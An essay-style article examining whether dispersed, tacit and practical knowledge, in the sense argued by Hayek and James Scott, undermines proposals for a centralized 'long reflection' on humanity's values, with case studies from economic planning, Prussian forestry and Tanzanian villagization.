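# Dispersed and practical knowledge as objections to centralized moral deliberation

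## What is the long reflection, and what is the knowledge objection to it?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, having made existential risk very low, would work out what is of value before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of what humanity could become. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both founders of the effective altruism movement, have done most to promote the idea of a long reflection. They argue that since people in earlier centuries confidently accepted slavery, people today probably accept something that their descendants will find just as bad. A civilization that spread across the galaxy now would spread its moral mistakes too.

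Much of the debate about the long reflection concerns whether humanity could bring it about and who would hold power during it. Another objection draws on several twentieth-century critics of planning, who argued that a central authority cannot obtain much of the knowledge on which a society runs. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument about economies, the political scientist James Scott about state schemes to remake farming and cities, and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott about politics conducted from a rulebook. The knowledge objection is that if moral knowledge resembles the knowledge they had in mind, a civilization could reflect for ten thousand years and still miss much of what it needed to know. All three made their arguments before anyone had proposed a long reflection, so applying them to it is largely reconstruction.

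### Versions of the proposal

Ord set out the best-known version in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity should first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, then undertake the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. He arrives at this sequence by asking what humanity would do if it were a single coherent agent. He thinks people need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each bold and possibly irreversible action, but the reflection doesn't have to end in a finished moral theory. He is also wary of a homogeneous world state, and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would serve security better.

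Ord trusts debate to guide the long reflection, and writes that the more a culture encourages rigorous argument, the more the truth of an idea helps it to spread. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Arden Koehler asked him whether the reflection might just look like politics. He replied that present political discourse falls far short of what he has in mind. He wants a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who is strong today.

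MacAskill gave a more vivid picture two years earlier, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Perhaps 10 billion people, with far greater intelligence and empirical understanding than people today, would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. If civilization lasts a billion years, that is 1/100,000 of its lifespan. MacAskill left the structure of the debate open. He wanted people to lock in as little as possible, commit to no single moral method, and pursue things that help on almost any view, such as better empathy and more time to think. If some disagreements persisted, civilization could compromise by devoting one part of itself to art and flourishing and another to pure bliss.

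*Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection of early statements of the idea, includes another interview in which MacAskill says the period could last perhaps a million years. AI systems would do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans would continue to judge what is right and wrong, at least for a long time. He also considers dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one per person, and letting people trade instead of seeking a common verdict. He thinks this would turn out fairly well, but that many people might miss the correct answer if there is one. He would hope for people to converge given enough time and information, and if they didn't, he would doubt that there was a fact to find.

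In 2018 MacAskill relied on debate alone, but his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also relies on cultural evolution, meaning change in customs through variation, imitation and differing success. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* highlights the book's "political experimentalism": more cultural and intellectual diversity, free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave worse societies for better ones, and charter cities, which try out their own rules. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, notes that the book also criticizes world government, partly out of concern about moral homogeneity, but he thinks its experimentalism amounts to a call for diversity with little theory of institutions behind it. The only political experiment he finds the book praising is China's charter cities under Deng Xiaoping.

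MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) places the long reflection within a broader idea. It defines viatopia as a stage that society passes through on its way to a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stage, and there may be others. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks the destination in advance, and with solving urgent problems piecemeal, which he finds insufficient for the arrival of superintelligent AI. His provisional list of conditions starts with goods that would help a society whatever its members' aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes conditions for steering well: many futures stay open, people are able and motivated to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation lets better arguments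 win over time.

Wiblin's summary of an interview with MacAskill, recorded in February 2026, includes a comparison with the US Constitutional Convention to illustrate that a society can lock in a deliberative process that allows experiment without locking in an outcome. MacAskill also argued in the interview that any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflecting, and that good reflection tends to grow out of dealings between people. MacAskill supports the long reflection, but this argument goes some way towards the knowledge objection.

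Not every defender has moved in this direction. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, describes Ord's idea as a "collective planning process" and argues that humanity should not let the unplanned decisions of private actors transform the universe. The essay concedes that freezing progress for 1,000 years is untenable, and reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. It proposes using AI to speed up the reflection. Once AI can do cognitive work, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a millennium.

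### The objection in steps

The knowledge objection has no canonical statement. Its target is a single forum, meaning one deliberative body, or one linked process, whose conclusion would guide the whole of civilization. It can run as follows:

1. The conclusion of a long reflection deserves to guide civilization only if it leaves out no large and important part of the knowledge that bears on what is of value.
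2. A large and important part of that knowledge is dispersed, tacit or practical, or does not exist yet.
3. People cannot convey most of that part to a forum.
4. A forum can base its conclusion only on knowledge that reaches it.
5. Therefore the conclusion of a forum would not deserve to guide civilization.

The terms in premise 2 mean different things. Dispersed knowledge is divided among many people, none of whom has all of it. For example, a tenant, a landlord and a bailiff each know part of what an eviction does. Tacit knowledge is what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as what made an apology seem insincere. People show practical knowledge by doing something well, and they learn it by taking part, as a hospice nurse learns to sit with the dying in ways that no manual fully describes. Knowledge that does not yet exist is what nobody will know until someone has tried a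 new way of living.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A good survey could collect many dispersed facts if people were willing to report them. It would capture much less of what people know but cannot put into words, and no survey could reveal what nobody has yet learned.

MacAskill's 2018 view of moral knowledge would undercut premise 2 altogether. He told Wiblin and Harris that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary and a priori, so people who act on a mistaken moral belief get no empirical feedback and can discover the mistake only by reflecting. Ethics would then be rather like mathematics, and it would hardly matter who has had which experiences. Part of the objection would survive, but it would apply to applying a moral theory rather than discovering one. For example, someone who had proved by reflection alone that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves,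 as hedonism claims, would still need to know how much of each different ways of life contain, and that knowledge is scattered among the people who live them.

A defender can also challenge Premise 1 by saying that a forum only has to do better than the alternative, which may not require knowing nearly everything. *For A Deep Reflection* takes roughly this line, predicting that settlement without a plan would lose most of the available value to ruthless competition for resources. To answer this, an objector would have to argue that some less centralized arrangement would use more of the relevant knowledge than a forum could, and would also avoid the competition that the essay predicts.

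### Which tasks would a forum centralize?

A long reflection involves gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and carrying it out. A proposal can centralize one of these tasks and leave the others dispersed, and proposals differ considerably in which tasks they centralize.

| Version | Gathering the evidence | Reaching the verdict | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Spread out, through public debate | Central: one lasting consensus | Mostly unspecified; minimal binding rules for safety |
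| MacAskill's early interviews | Spread over some 10 billion people, with AI supplying arguments | Central if views converge; otherwise a compromise | Possibly split between value systems |
| *What We Owe the Future* | Spread over diverse societies | Partly left to cultural evolution | Some central limits, for instance on conquest |
| *Viatopia* | Open | A protected process, with no set outcome | Open |
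| *For A Deep Reflection* | Largely done by AI | Central, with help from superintelligence | Central: no major unplanned action by private actors |

The objection in its full form fits the last row best. It largely fails against *What We Owe the Future*, because the main thing that book added was an emphasis on knowledge gained by living in different ways. The early interviews and *The Precipice* fall between. Neither proposes handing the evidence to a committee, but both express the hope that a debate among billions of people will produce one answer. Even a debate that included everyone would leave out knowledge that people can't put into words or that others don't take up.

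A spread-out search can also end in a central verdict. Reason reports that in one of MacAskill's good futures, people use reason and evidence to agree on the best possible future and then promote it. Even if many societies have run experiments by then, somebody must compare the results. That raises premise 3 again, because the inhabitants may have learned things that an outside observer cannot pick up from their reports.

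### The nearest existing criticisms

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects mainly to the pause. He argues that many small local choices move together and, within a few decades, add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. To prevent this for centuries, humanity would need coordination far stronger and more intrusive than it needs to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic, and this would amount to world government. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the pause might last forever.

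Those points are about government and stagnation. Hanson's post touches on knowledge only in its closing remark, where he guesses that the proponents don't talk enough to social scientists. That guess is about something a few philosophers have failed to learn and could learn by reading more. Schliesser's complaint that MacAskill shows little theoretical interest in social institutions is of the same kind.

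Hanson's account of change implies a knowledge problem, though he does not draw it out. Anyone enforcing a pause would have to know in advance which of countless small choices would add up to something irreversible. Ord asks only for confidence before each bold step, which is less than a general freeze. That helps when irreversible changes result from recognizable decisions, such as launching a settlement ship, but much less when they build up gradually, with no single step that anyone would have thought to refer to a forum.

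Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) comes closer, but much of it consists of objections that don't depend on what a forum could know. The first concerns the order of decisions. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power, and creating either is exactly the kind of step that the reflection was supposed to examine first. *Long reflection*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the same criticism and extends it to space colonization and cognitive enhancement. Stocker also expects defection. If the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain enough, some group will go early, and everyone's knowledge of this makes waiting even less attractive. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain the arrangement.

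Stocker doubts that moral philosophy can be done well in a vacuum. He finds two assumptions in MacAskill's picture: that a philosopher's circumstances can only damage the work, and that philosophy resembles computation, so that more and cleverer people thinking for longer will produce more of it. He grants that both probably hold for pure mathematics. His counterexample is Thucydides, who wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last for all time and could not have written it without living in a particular place under particular pressures. One historian is weak evidence for a claim about moral philosophy, and 10 billion people living out their lives over 10,000 years would hardly be a vacuum. Stocker answers the second point by arguing that the reflecting society would have pressures of its own, and that its philosophers might defend whatever it depended on, much as Aristotle defended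 slavery. For example, people who had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems might not judge fairly whether those systems had mattered.

Stocker also borrows Isaiah Berlin's idea that good ways of life can exclude one another, as those of Athens and Sparta did, so no single way of organizing society is best. This differs from the knowledge objection, which applies even if there is a best way. If Berlin is right, even a forum with perfect information would not find one.

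A reader's comment on *For A Deep Reflection* may be the most direct statement of the worry about untried knowledge. The reader argues that any step of reasoning can be wrong, so a long chain of steps with no check against the world will probably contain a serious mistake. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that 100 steps are all sound is about 37%. This figure overstates the danger for careful work, because philosophers can catch some errors by reaching the same conclusion through different arguments. The reader proposes trying things, in morality as much as anywhere else, and so reflecting while expanding. This assumes that trying things can show a moral belief to be mistaken, which MacAskill denied in 2018. His later interest in where people choose to migrate suggests that he no longer denies it so flatly.

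## Does Hayek's argument against central planning apply to moral questions?

Hayek's argument grew out of a dispute over whether a socialist economy could work. *Hayek and Socialism* (Caldwell, 1997) traces the dispute to the end of the First World War, when the sociologist Otto Neurath proposed running the whole economy from one office and keeping the accounts in physical quantities instead of money. The economist Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that if the state owns all the factories, machines and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Managers might know many ways to make something, but without prices they couldn't work out which was the least wasteful.

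Some socialists answered that planners could calculate the right prices. In 1933 the economist Henry Dickinson argued that a system of equations can represent any economy, and that planners could solve the equations that markets solve under capitalism. Hayek first objected to the labour of collecting the information and repeatedly solving hundreds of thousands of equations. He later argued that much of the information would never reach the planners. The knowledge objection to the long reflection starts from this later argument.

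### Why planners lack the data

Economists of the time mostly studied equilibrium, a state in which everyone's plans fit together. In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) complained that this analysis consists largely of tautologies, which explain nothing about the real world without an account of how people come to know things. The standard theory assumed that everyone had the same correct information. As Caldwell recounts, Hayek replied that knowledge is dispersed and people act on their own beliefs about the future and each other. He thought the central question of all social science was how a society uses dispersed knowledge.

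Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, first considers a planner who has all the relevant information, including people's preferences and the available means of production. Allocating resources would then be a calculation. In the solution, the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods is the same in every use. This rate is the amount of one good that a user could give up for a little more of the other without being worse off. For example, one factory might be able to give up 3 kg of copper for an extra 1 kg of tin without loss, while another would need only 1 kg of copper to make up for losing 1 kg of tin. If the first gives the second 2 kg of copper for 1 kg of tin, both gain. The calculation is complete when no such exchange remains.

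Hayek objects that nobody ever has these data. The pieces that people hold are incomplete and often contradict one another, and many concern particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Statistics would not give planners this knowledge, because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and whether a plan makes sense may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

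That person has a different problem, since he knows his own surroundings but little about the rest of the economy. Hayek uses the market for tin to show how prices help him:

1. Somewhere a new use for tin appears, or a source of supply fails. Only a few people know which.
2. Those people bid for more tin or look for other supplies, and the price rises.
3. Other users respond to the higher price by cutting back where tin is worth least to them, or by switching to a substitute.
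4. Demand for the substitutes rises, and so do their prices. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made of tin.
5. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

Hayek thinks it significant that the users don't need to know the cause. They need to know only that tin is now worth more elsewhere, and they can learn this from the price. He grants that the adjustment is never perfect and that it works less well when prices are rigid.

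### Could planners find prices by trial and error?

The Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but denied that the prices must come from markets. In the scheme he published in 1936 and 1937, as Caldwell describes it, people would still choose their jobs and buy consumer goods freely. A Central Planning Board would announce provisional prices for capital and the other means of production. Managers of state firms would treat these prices as fixed and choose the cheapest combination of inputs and the most profitable level of output. The Board would then lower the price of any good that piled up unsold and raise the price of any that ran short. Lange thought the Board might need fewer attempts than a market to find the right prices, because it would know far more about the whole economy than any entrepreneur.

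Hayek asked how often the Board would change its prices. A change in one price requires different changes in hundreds of others, and conditions would shift again before the Board had finished. He suspected that Lange had spent so long with models of an economy at rest that he mistook continual adjustment for a single correction. Hayek also asked how managers would know the cheapest way to make something. In a market, firms find out by trying to undercut each other. Managers told to minimize costs would already need the knowledge that this competition produces, and a faster computer, which Lange later offered as his answer, would not obviously supply it.

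*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, extends this second reply. People hold sporting contests and examinations because they don't know in advance who will win, and Hayek thinks economic competition is useful for the same reason. It reveals which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods. Much of this knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities. People could not fully describe this ability to a government agency, and they can use it well only when prices indicate where to look. Planners therefore cannot collect some of the knowledge that people already have, or obtain the knowledge that people would acquire only by competing.

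Hayek accepts that where competition is useful, nobody can test how much of what could be discovered it has discovered, because the test would require already knowing the answers. He thinks people can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. Even that comparison may not show whether the discoveries were good ones. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that a fast pace of discovery does not show that competition serves the common good, because the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable.

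### Is moral knowledge the kind that Hayek meant?

Hayek grants in his 1945 essay that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command the available scientific knowledge, although somebody would have to choose them. He uses "scientific knowledge" to mean knowledge of general rules. If the long reflection needs mainly general moral principles, as MacAskill's 2018 view of moral truth suggests, this concession supports using a forum.

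The argument also depends on rapid change. Hayek writes that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that planning would be far less difficult if people could make detailed plans long in advance and keep to them. Knowing that a steamer has an empty hold is useful for a few days. However, whether suffering is bad does not vary from week to week, and a forum that sits for 10,000 years could wait for slow reports. Hayek draws a similar contrast in 1968 between markets, which uncover temporary circumstances, and science, which looks for lasting regularities, so that its discoveries have ample time to prove their value.

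If ethics resembles science in this way, Hayek's case against planners does not apply to it directly. But he also lists science among the activities that use competition to discover what nobody yet knows. No central body decides what all physicists will believe, and rival groups gain by proving each other wrong. A long reflection modelled on science would therefore have many independent centres and no deadline for a final verdict. Whether it would still count as a forum depends on how closely the centres were linked and whether civilization waited for them to agree.

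### What can a theorist of justice know?

Some moral questions depend on particular circumstances. The philosopher Gregory Robson argues this in "Justice Theorizing and Local Knowledge", a chapter of *Exploring the Political Economy and Social Philosophy of F. A. Hayek* (2018), edited by Boettke, Lemke and Storr. He compares a central planner with a theorist who tries to work out from a desk what people owe each other. The theorist has to describe people in general terms, such as "citizen" or "rational animal", and so leaves out facts that affect how others should treat them.

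In one of Robson's examples, Bill steals a shirt from Jane. The shirt's colour seems irrelevant to what he owes her. But suppose Jane loves dark blue, this was her only dark blue shirt, and Bill took it to upset her. The colour now helps to show how bad the theft was. Robson argues that facts which seem trivial separately can matter in combination, and that a theorist cannot check all the combinations in advance. He imagines fifteen such facts, which can combine in more than 32,000 ways. A theorist can reply with the general principle that stealing to hurt someone is worse than ordinary theft. Robson accepts the principle but says that it holds only if other things are equal, which makes it much less useful in a particular case.

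He also discusses the economist John Roemer's proposal to compensate smokers who develop lung cancer, on the ground that people often take up smoking because of circumstances they did not choose. Robson replies that the scheme might be wrong for a particular society, for instance if local officials manipulated it or if people saw the payments as a way of buying votes. This example supports the knowledge objection less than the shirt example does, because a forum that had centuries to deliberate could send investigators to find out whether officials are corrupt.

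Robson thinks theorists can defend general principles, and can condemn exploitation and involuntary servitude without local knowledge. The limits he describes therefore don't apply to slavery, the long reflection's best-known motivating case. On his account, a forum could perhaps supply the broad confidence that Ord asks for, but it would lack the local knowledge to tell particular communities what to do.

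His argument counts more strongly against a forum when he turns to how people apply principles. He supposes that living by John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off placed unacceptable psychological burdens on the members of some society. Sensible citizens would then amend the principle for the sake of justice itself, and they would be better placed than the theorist to see the need. If this is right, a forum that settled its principles before anyone had lived under them would lack some of the evidence for and against them.

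Robson's theorist still differs from Hayek's planner. Robson quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz, who holds that there is no truth about what prices should be apart from what customers are paying. But Robson believes there are truths about how two people should treat each other, even when no theorist can state them. Hayek's planner lacks information that a market would have to create, whereas the theorist often lacks access to something already true, which a better inquiry might find.

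### Does anything work like a price for moral questions?

Robson suspects that theorists may be worse off than socialist planners, partly because planners could at least look up prices on international markets, while nothing like a price shows who owes what to whom. He doesn't discuss each function of prices separately. Prices compress information, reward people for using it, adjust to changing circumstances, and coordinate people who disagree about ends. Moral life has partial substitutes for some of these functions, and they vary considerably in quality.

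Praise, blame and resentment compress information, as prices do. Brianne Wolf, in another chapter of the volume edited by Boettke and colleagues, explains that Adam Smith treated emotions as a way for people to convey their experiences and understand those of others. A neighbour who sees a tenant's anger learns that the tenant feels wronged, without hearing the whole history. But while a buyer of tin can ignore the cause of a price rise, a landlord may resent a law against eviction as strongly as a tenant resents being homeless, and the neighbour needs to know the history behind each complaint to decide which is just.

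Rewards are weaker still. A shipper who finds an empty hold makes money by filling it, but someone who notices that an accepted practice is cruel may gain nothing, and may lose friends or a job by mentioning it. Approval often goes to people who repeat what their group already believes, so it can reward moral conformity more than moral discovery. Moral reformers are sometimes admired, but often only after they die, so the prospect of admiration is a weak incentive.

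Prices also update constantly, and Adam Frost's chapter in the same collection shows what can happen when they stop. Nearly 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, and the government seems to have taken almost a year to grasp how severe it was. Frost argues that violence, ideology and censorship contributed, but that closing local markets also removed the soaring food prices that would have alerted officials sooner. Moral customs and laws usually change over decades. Opinion polls are quicker, but they measure what people think is right, which may be mistaken. A forum working over centuries could rely on slow signals when considering principles, but it would need faster ones to notice a wrong as it happened.

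Hayek's account of how people who disagree can coordinate is the part of his argument that applies best to morality. Property, contract and religious toleration let people live together without sharing a religion or an idea of the good life. These rules are less useful when the aim is to reach a common conclusion. In *Human agency and convergence*, Munger (2016) compares that task to an old problem in economics. Léon Walras, a founder of equilibrium theory, explained how a market reaches the right prices by imagining an auctioneer who adjusts them. Munger argues that a leading account of how citizens could settle on shared public reasons relies on a similar fiction, an imaginary parliamentarian who rules on the debate.

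Without a moral price to guide it, a forum could try Lange's method by announcing a provisional verdict, watching for trouble and revising it. Lange's Board would learn of its mistakes when goods ran out or piled up, but a mistaken moral verdict may not cause any visible shortage. Its victims may be unable to complain, as enslaved people often were, or may have grown used to their treatment. The forum would need some independent way of recognizing moral failure, but how to recognize it is part of what the forum would be trying to work out.

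### Does a society need a shared ranking of ends?

Hayek had a second argument against planning that concerns values more directly. Caldwell finds it in a 1939 essay and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Under a comprehensive plan, the planners have to decide whether, say, new hospitals matter more than new housing, and people don't agree on such things in enough detail. The planners must therefore impose a "detailed code of values" that the public has never accepted. Hayek thought this would push even democratic socialists towards authoritarian government.

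A defender of the long reflection could accept all of this, because the reflection would come before the plan, and people would reach agreement by argument instead of having a code imposed on them. But in the 1968 lecture, Hayek argues that a large society doesn't need such agreement. Unlike a firm or household, a market order doesn't serve a single ranked list of aims. It lets people pursue their own ends, including opposed ones, and uses the knowledge of everyone who takes part. Hayek admits that people therefore often satisfy ends that most of them would consider less important before more important ones.

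Hayek's argument supports the claim that people can cooperate without ranking their ends. It doesn't give a method for finding the right ranking or show that no right ranking exists. Anyone who thinks that some ways of using the galaxy are far better than others will still want to know which ones are better. MacAskill's idea of letting people trade shares of the universe is close to Hayek's solution, but Hayek's argument gives no reason to think that the owners would be more likely to find out which uses are best.

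Slave markets are a clear example of the gap. Their prices reflected the demand for labour and coordinated buyers and sellers with different purposes, but the ends of the enslaved people counted for almost nothing because they were the goods being sold. A market gives weight to people's ends according to what they can offer in exchange. Somebody has to decide who may own things, who may trade and what nobody may sell before prices can coordinate trade. If a civilization handed out shares of the universe, it would first have to decide whether animals or conscious AI systems should receive any.

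### Could there be rules that nobody has thought of?

Hayek's point about discovery may carry over to morality better than his point about prices. In "Justificatory Failures and Moral Entrepreneurs", another chapter of the 2018 volume, Brian Kogelmann applies the point about discovery to public reason liberalism, the view that a state may enforce a rule only if everyone subject to it has reason to accept it. Critics say that modern societies are too diverse for any rule to pass this test. In Kogelmann's illustration, five people consider five possible rules, and each person rejects a different one as worse than having no rule, so all five rules fail.

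Kogelmann replies that this proves the critics' point only if the five rules are the only ones possible. Nobody has a complete list of the rules people could live by, and a sixth might be acceptable to everyone. He therefore wants institutions that encourage people to look for it. He thinks theories that stress democracy's ability to find good answers explain how people might discover such rules, but not why anyone would try. He proposes having many competing centres of government, so that "moral entrepreneurs" have something to gain by finding rules that others can accept.

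An incomplete list is not necessarily missing an acceptable rule. But the gap in the critics' argument still matters for a long reflection, because a debate among the moral views that exist today might conclude that no compromise is possible when the best compromise was one that nobody had suggested. In *Epistemic Democracy*, Müller draws on Hayek, as others have in criticizing deliberative democracy, to make the similar point that under certain conditions even unbiased deliberators will never converge on the best available policy. A forum could reduce the danger by keeping its agenda open and rewarding new proposals, which would give it some of the advantages of competition while keeping the final verdict central.

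Kogelmann is looking for rules that everyone can accept, which may not be the best rules, but his chapter also raises a problem for the hope that people will converge on the truth. Some defenders of public reason say that people would agree if they reasoned perfectly. Kogelmann answers that nobody has produced an uncontroversial proof of this, and that the conclusions of idealized reasoners may be inaccessible to the actual people who must live by them. The same reply could be made to MacAskill's account of the long reflection, though Kogelmann is not writing about it. MacAskill pictures participants with far greater intelligence, and anyone who could not follow their arguments would have to take the verdict on trust.

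### Do inherited rules carry moral knowledge?

Hayek extended his argument to morals. As early as 1945, he wrote that the problem of using knowledge that no one person has arises with language and most of our cultural inheritance, as well as with prices. People constantly follow rules whose point they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not individually have. For example, a merchant who keeps a promise to a stranger may think only that promises are binding. He need not know that a general habit of keeping them makes trade cheaper for everyone.

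In his later books Hayek explained how such rules could come to carry knowledge. Groups adopted different customs, often for bad reasons or for none, and the groups whose customs suited them grew and attracted imitators. A rule that survived may reflect the results of many unrecorded trials, so a philosopher who asks for its justification and hears no good answer has learned little about whether it is useful. In a passage that Robson quotes, the philosopher Gerald Gaus writes that people seldom know all the functions of a moral rule, so they can never fully weigh its advantages and disadvantages.

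Hayek was arguing against people he called constructivist rationalists. *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs* describes constructivism as the belief that human reason can stand apart from society and design a civilization, together with a rejection of tradition and a demand for rational justification of values. A forum that tried to derive a complete ethics from first principles would fit this description, but one that started from existing moral practices and looked for faults in them would not. According to the same article, Hayek also hoped that a rational understanding of what traditions do could replace the weakening authority of religion and custom. He was therefore relying on people to work out by reflection when to defer to tradition.

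If Hayek's account of selection is correct, it supports only limited trust in inherited rules. A rule spreads because it helps a group grow or attract imitators, and groups have also grown by conquest and slavery. A rule's survival is therefore some evidence that it helped people cooperate under past conditions, but much weaker evidence that it was just. A long reflection would also take place in conditions very different from those that shaped inherited rules. Customs that developed among farmers and traders were never tested on digital minds or the settlement of other star systems.

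Hayek sometimes took a stronger position against moral reasoning. Kogelmann opens his chapter with a passage from the essay "Kinds of Rationalism", in which Hayek says that reason can show people which values conflict and which matter only because they serve other values, but that beyond this "reason cannot help us further". If this is true, no forum could settle a conflict between ultimate values, however much its members knew. But the claim does not follow from the fact that knowledge is dispersed, so someone who accepts the tin example can still reject it. Even if Hayek is right, the members of a forum would have much to discuss, since many moral disputes may concern values that matter only because they serve other values.

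Hayek is more accommodating in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), where he writes that he does not wish to deny reason "the power to improve norms and institutions". He allows that people might recast their whole moral system, provided that they examine every part of it. Scholars dispute how much of the book is his own, because the philosopher W. W. Bartley III edited it heavily while Hayek was ill. But Hayek had already argued in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976) that people can criticize one inherited rule by testing whether it is consistent with the others they accept, though they cannot judge all of them at once from outside. Ten thousand years would leave time for much criticism of this sort, and neither Ord nor MacAskill has asked people to discard their existing morality before they begin.

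## What do failed state schemes show about practical knowledge?

A shipper who knows about an empty hold could tell a planner in one sentence, if the planner asked in time. James Scott was more interested in skills, which are much harder to convey. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) points out that his earlier books described peasant communities from their members' point of view. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he turned to the officials who tried to reorganize such communities and asked why so many plans to improve people's lives had ended badly.

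Scott starts from the problem that officials cannot tax, conscript or help people they can't find, so they simplify society until they can read and manage it from the centre. He calls this legibility. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the lead essay of a 2010 symposium on the book, he illustrates it with a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road for the same reason. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so these local names are useless to an ambulance dispatcher. The state's name, Route 77, might save a life.

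Simplification is therefore useful, but Scott thinks it becomes dangerous when officials forget how much they have left out and have the power to rebuild the world to match their records.

### Why did the planned forests decline?

In the 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a reliable income from the crown's forests. Foresters sorted trees into five size classes, calculated the timber in each and counted the trees in sample plots. With an estimate of how fast trees grow, they could work out how much to cut each year without running out. Their tables left out most of what villagers took from the forest, such as leaves for fodder, bark for medicine and twigs for kindling. They also left out nearly all the plants, insects and birds.

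The foresters then began to grow forests that resembled the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine of the same age in straight rows. Crews could tend these forests by following a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century, yields were steady and costs were low.

The first planting did well largely because the old mixed forest had left rich soil. Fallen wood, leaf litter and many kinds of animals had kept that soil fertile, and the foresters had removed them. Spruce takes roughly 80 years to mature, so the damage became obvious only in the second and third plantings. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30%. Trees of a single species and age were also more vulnerable to storms and disease. Foresters ended up buying fertilizers and insecticides and trying to bring back some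 of the missing animals.

Scott adds that the decline brought the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, into forestry. This is poor evidence for his explanation, because the word became common only in the 1980s, when Germans were worried about air pollution. The fall in yields is better evidence, because it shows that the foresters failed by their own standard, timber, after decades of results that seemed to prove them right.

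### What happened in Tanzania's ujamaa villages?

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted the country's scattered farmers to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water and where people would farm partly in common. He called the programme ujamaa, a Swahili word meaning roughly "familyhood". Joining was voluntary at first, and by 1973 only about two million people, some 15% of the population, lived in such villages. That November Nyerere announced that living in a village was now compulsory. Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy* recounts that the government increasingly used force to make people comply.

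Scott estimates that officials moved at least five million people between 1973 and 1976. In some places they destroyed the old houses so that families could not return. According to official figures, about 13 million people lived in villages by the end of the campaign, but many of them had not moved, because officials had registered their existing settlements as villages.

Officials in Tanzania's villagization program often chose sites beside main roads, which were easy to reach and supervise. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming, and many farmers had to walk a long way to usable plots. A farmer who had spent 20 years learning how one hillside drained knew much less about the land around the new village. Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere remarked that the 1.2 billion shillings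 spent on these imports would have bought every family a cow. Drought also caused part of the shortage, and villagization was not a failure in every respect, since primary schooling expanded quickly in the same decade.

Scholars have debated how well Scott's general account fits this case. Bähre and Lecocq introduced a special issue of *African Studies* that tested Scott's book against development projects across Africa. One contributor, the political scientist Leander Schneider, later wrote a book about rural policy under Nyerere. In a review reproduced on AbeBooks, the historian James Brennan praises it for showing the "peculiar, personalized, and self-destructive aspects" of villagization. If the outcome depended so much on particular leaders, villagization is weaker evidence about planning in general. Scott considered Schneider's book the best study of the subject.

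Scott's other cases differ in how they failed. Soviet collectivization contributed to famines that killed millions in the early 1930s. The collective farms were bad at producing food but made it much easier for the state to seize grain, so Scott thinks they succeeded as a means of control. Brasília, which Brazil's government built from nothing in the late 1950s, was a milder failure. Its planners made no lasting provision for the labourers who built it, and by 1980 three quarters of the population lived in settlements the planners had not foreseen.

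### What does a map made at the centre leave out?

Scott uses the Greek word metis for the knowledge these schemes overrode, which is practical knowledge fitted to a particular place and its changing conditions. In one of his examples, Native Americans told settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac would give a single date for a whole region, but the leaves respond to local warmth each spring, so the rule works whether spring comes early or late.

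This piece of metis can be stated in a sentence, so the settlers could learn it from one conversation. A harbour pilot's skill is much harder to pass on. A pilot can describe the main hazards to a captain, but also reacts to small changes in wind and current without working out why. Scott writes that people with metis are often "at a loss to explain it", in a passage that Robert Reamer quotes in *Markets and Metis* (2024). A central map leaves out this kind of knowledge partly because nobody can report it, and partly because the mapmakers want information they can compare across places, which knowledge useful in only one harbour does not provide.

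Scott also argues that formal systems depend on the informal knowledge they leave out. When Parisian taxi drivers had a grievance, they would obey every traffic regulation, and the streets would jam. Traffic normally moved because drivers knew which rules to bend and when.

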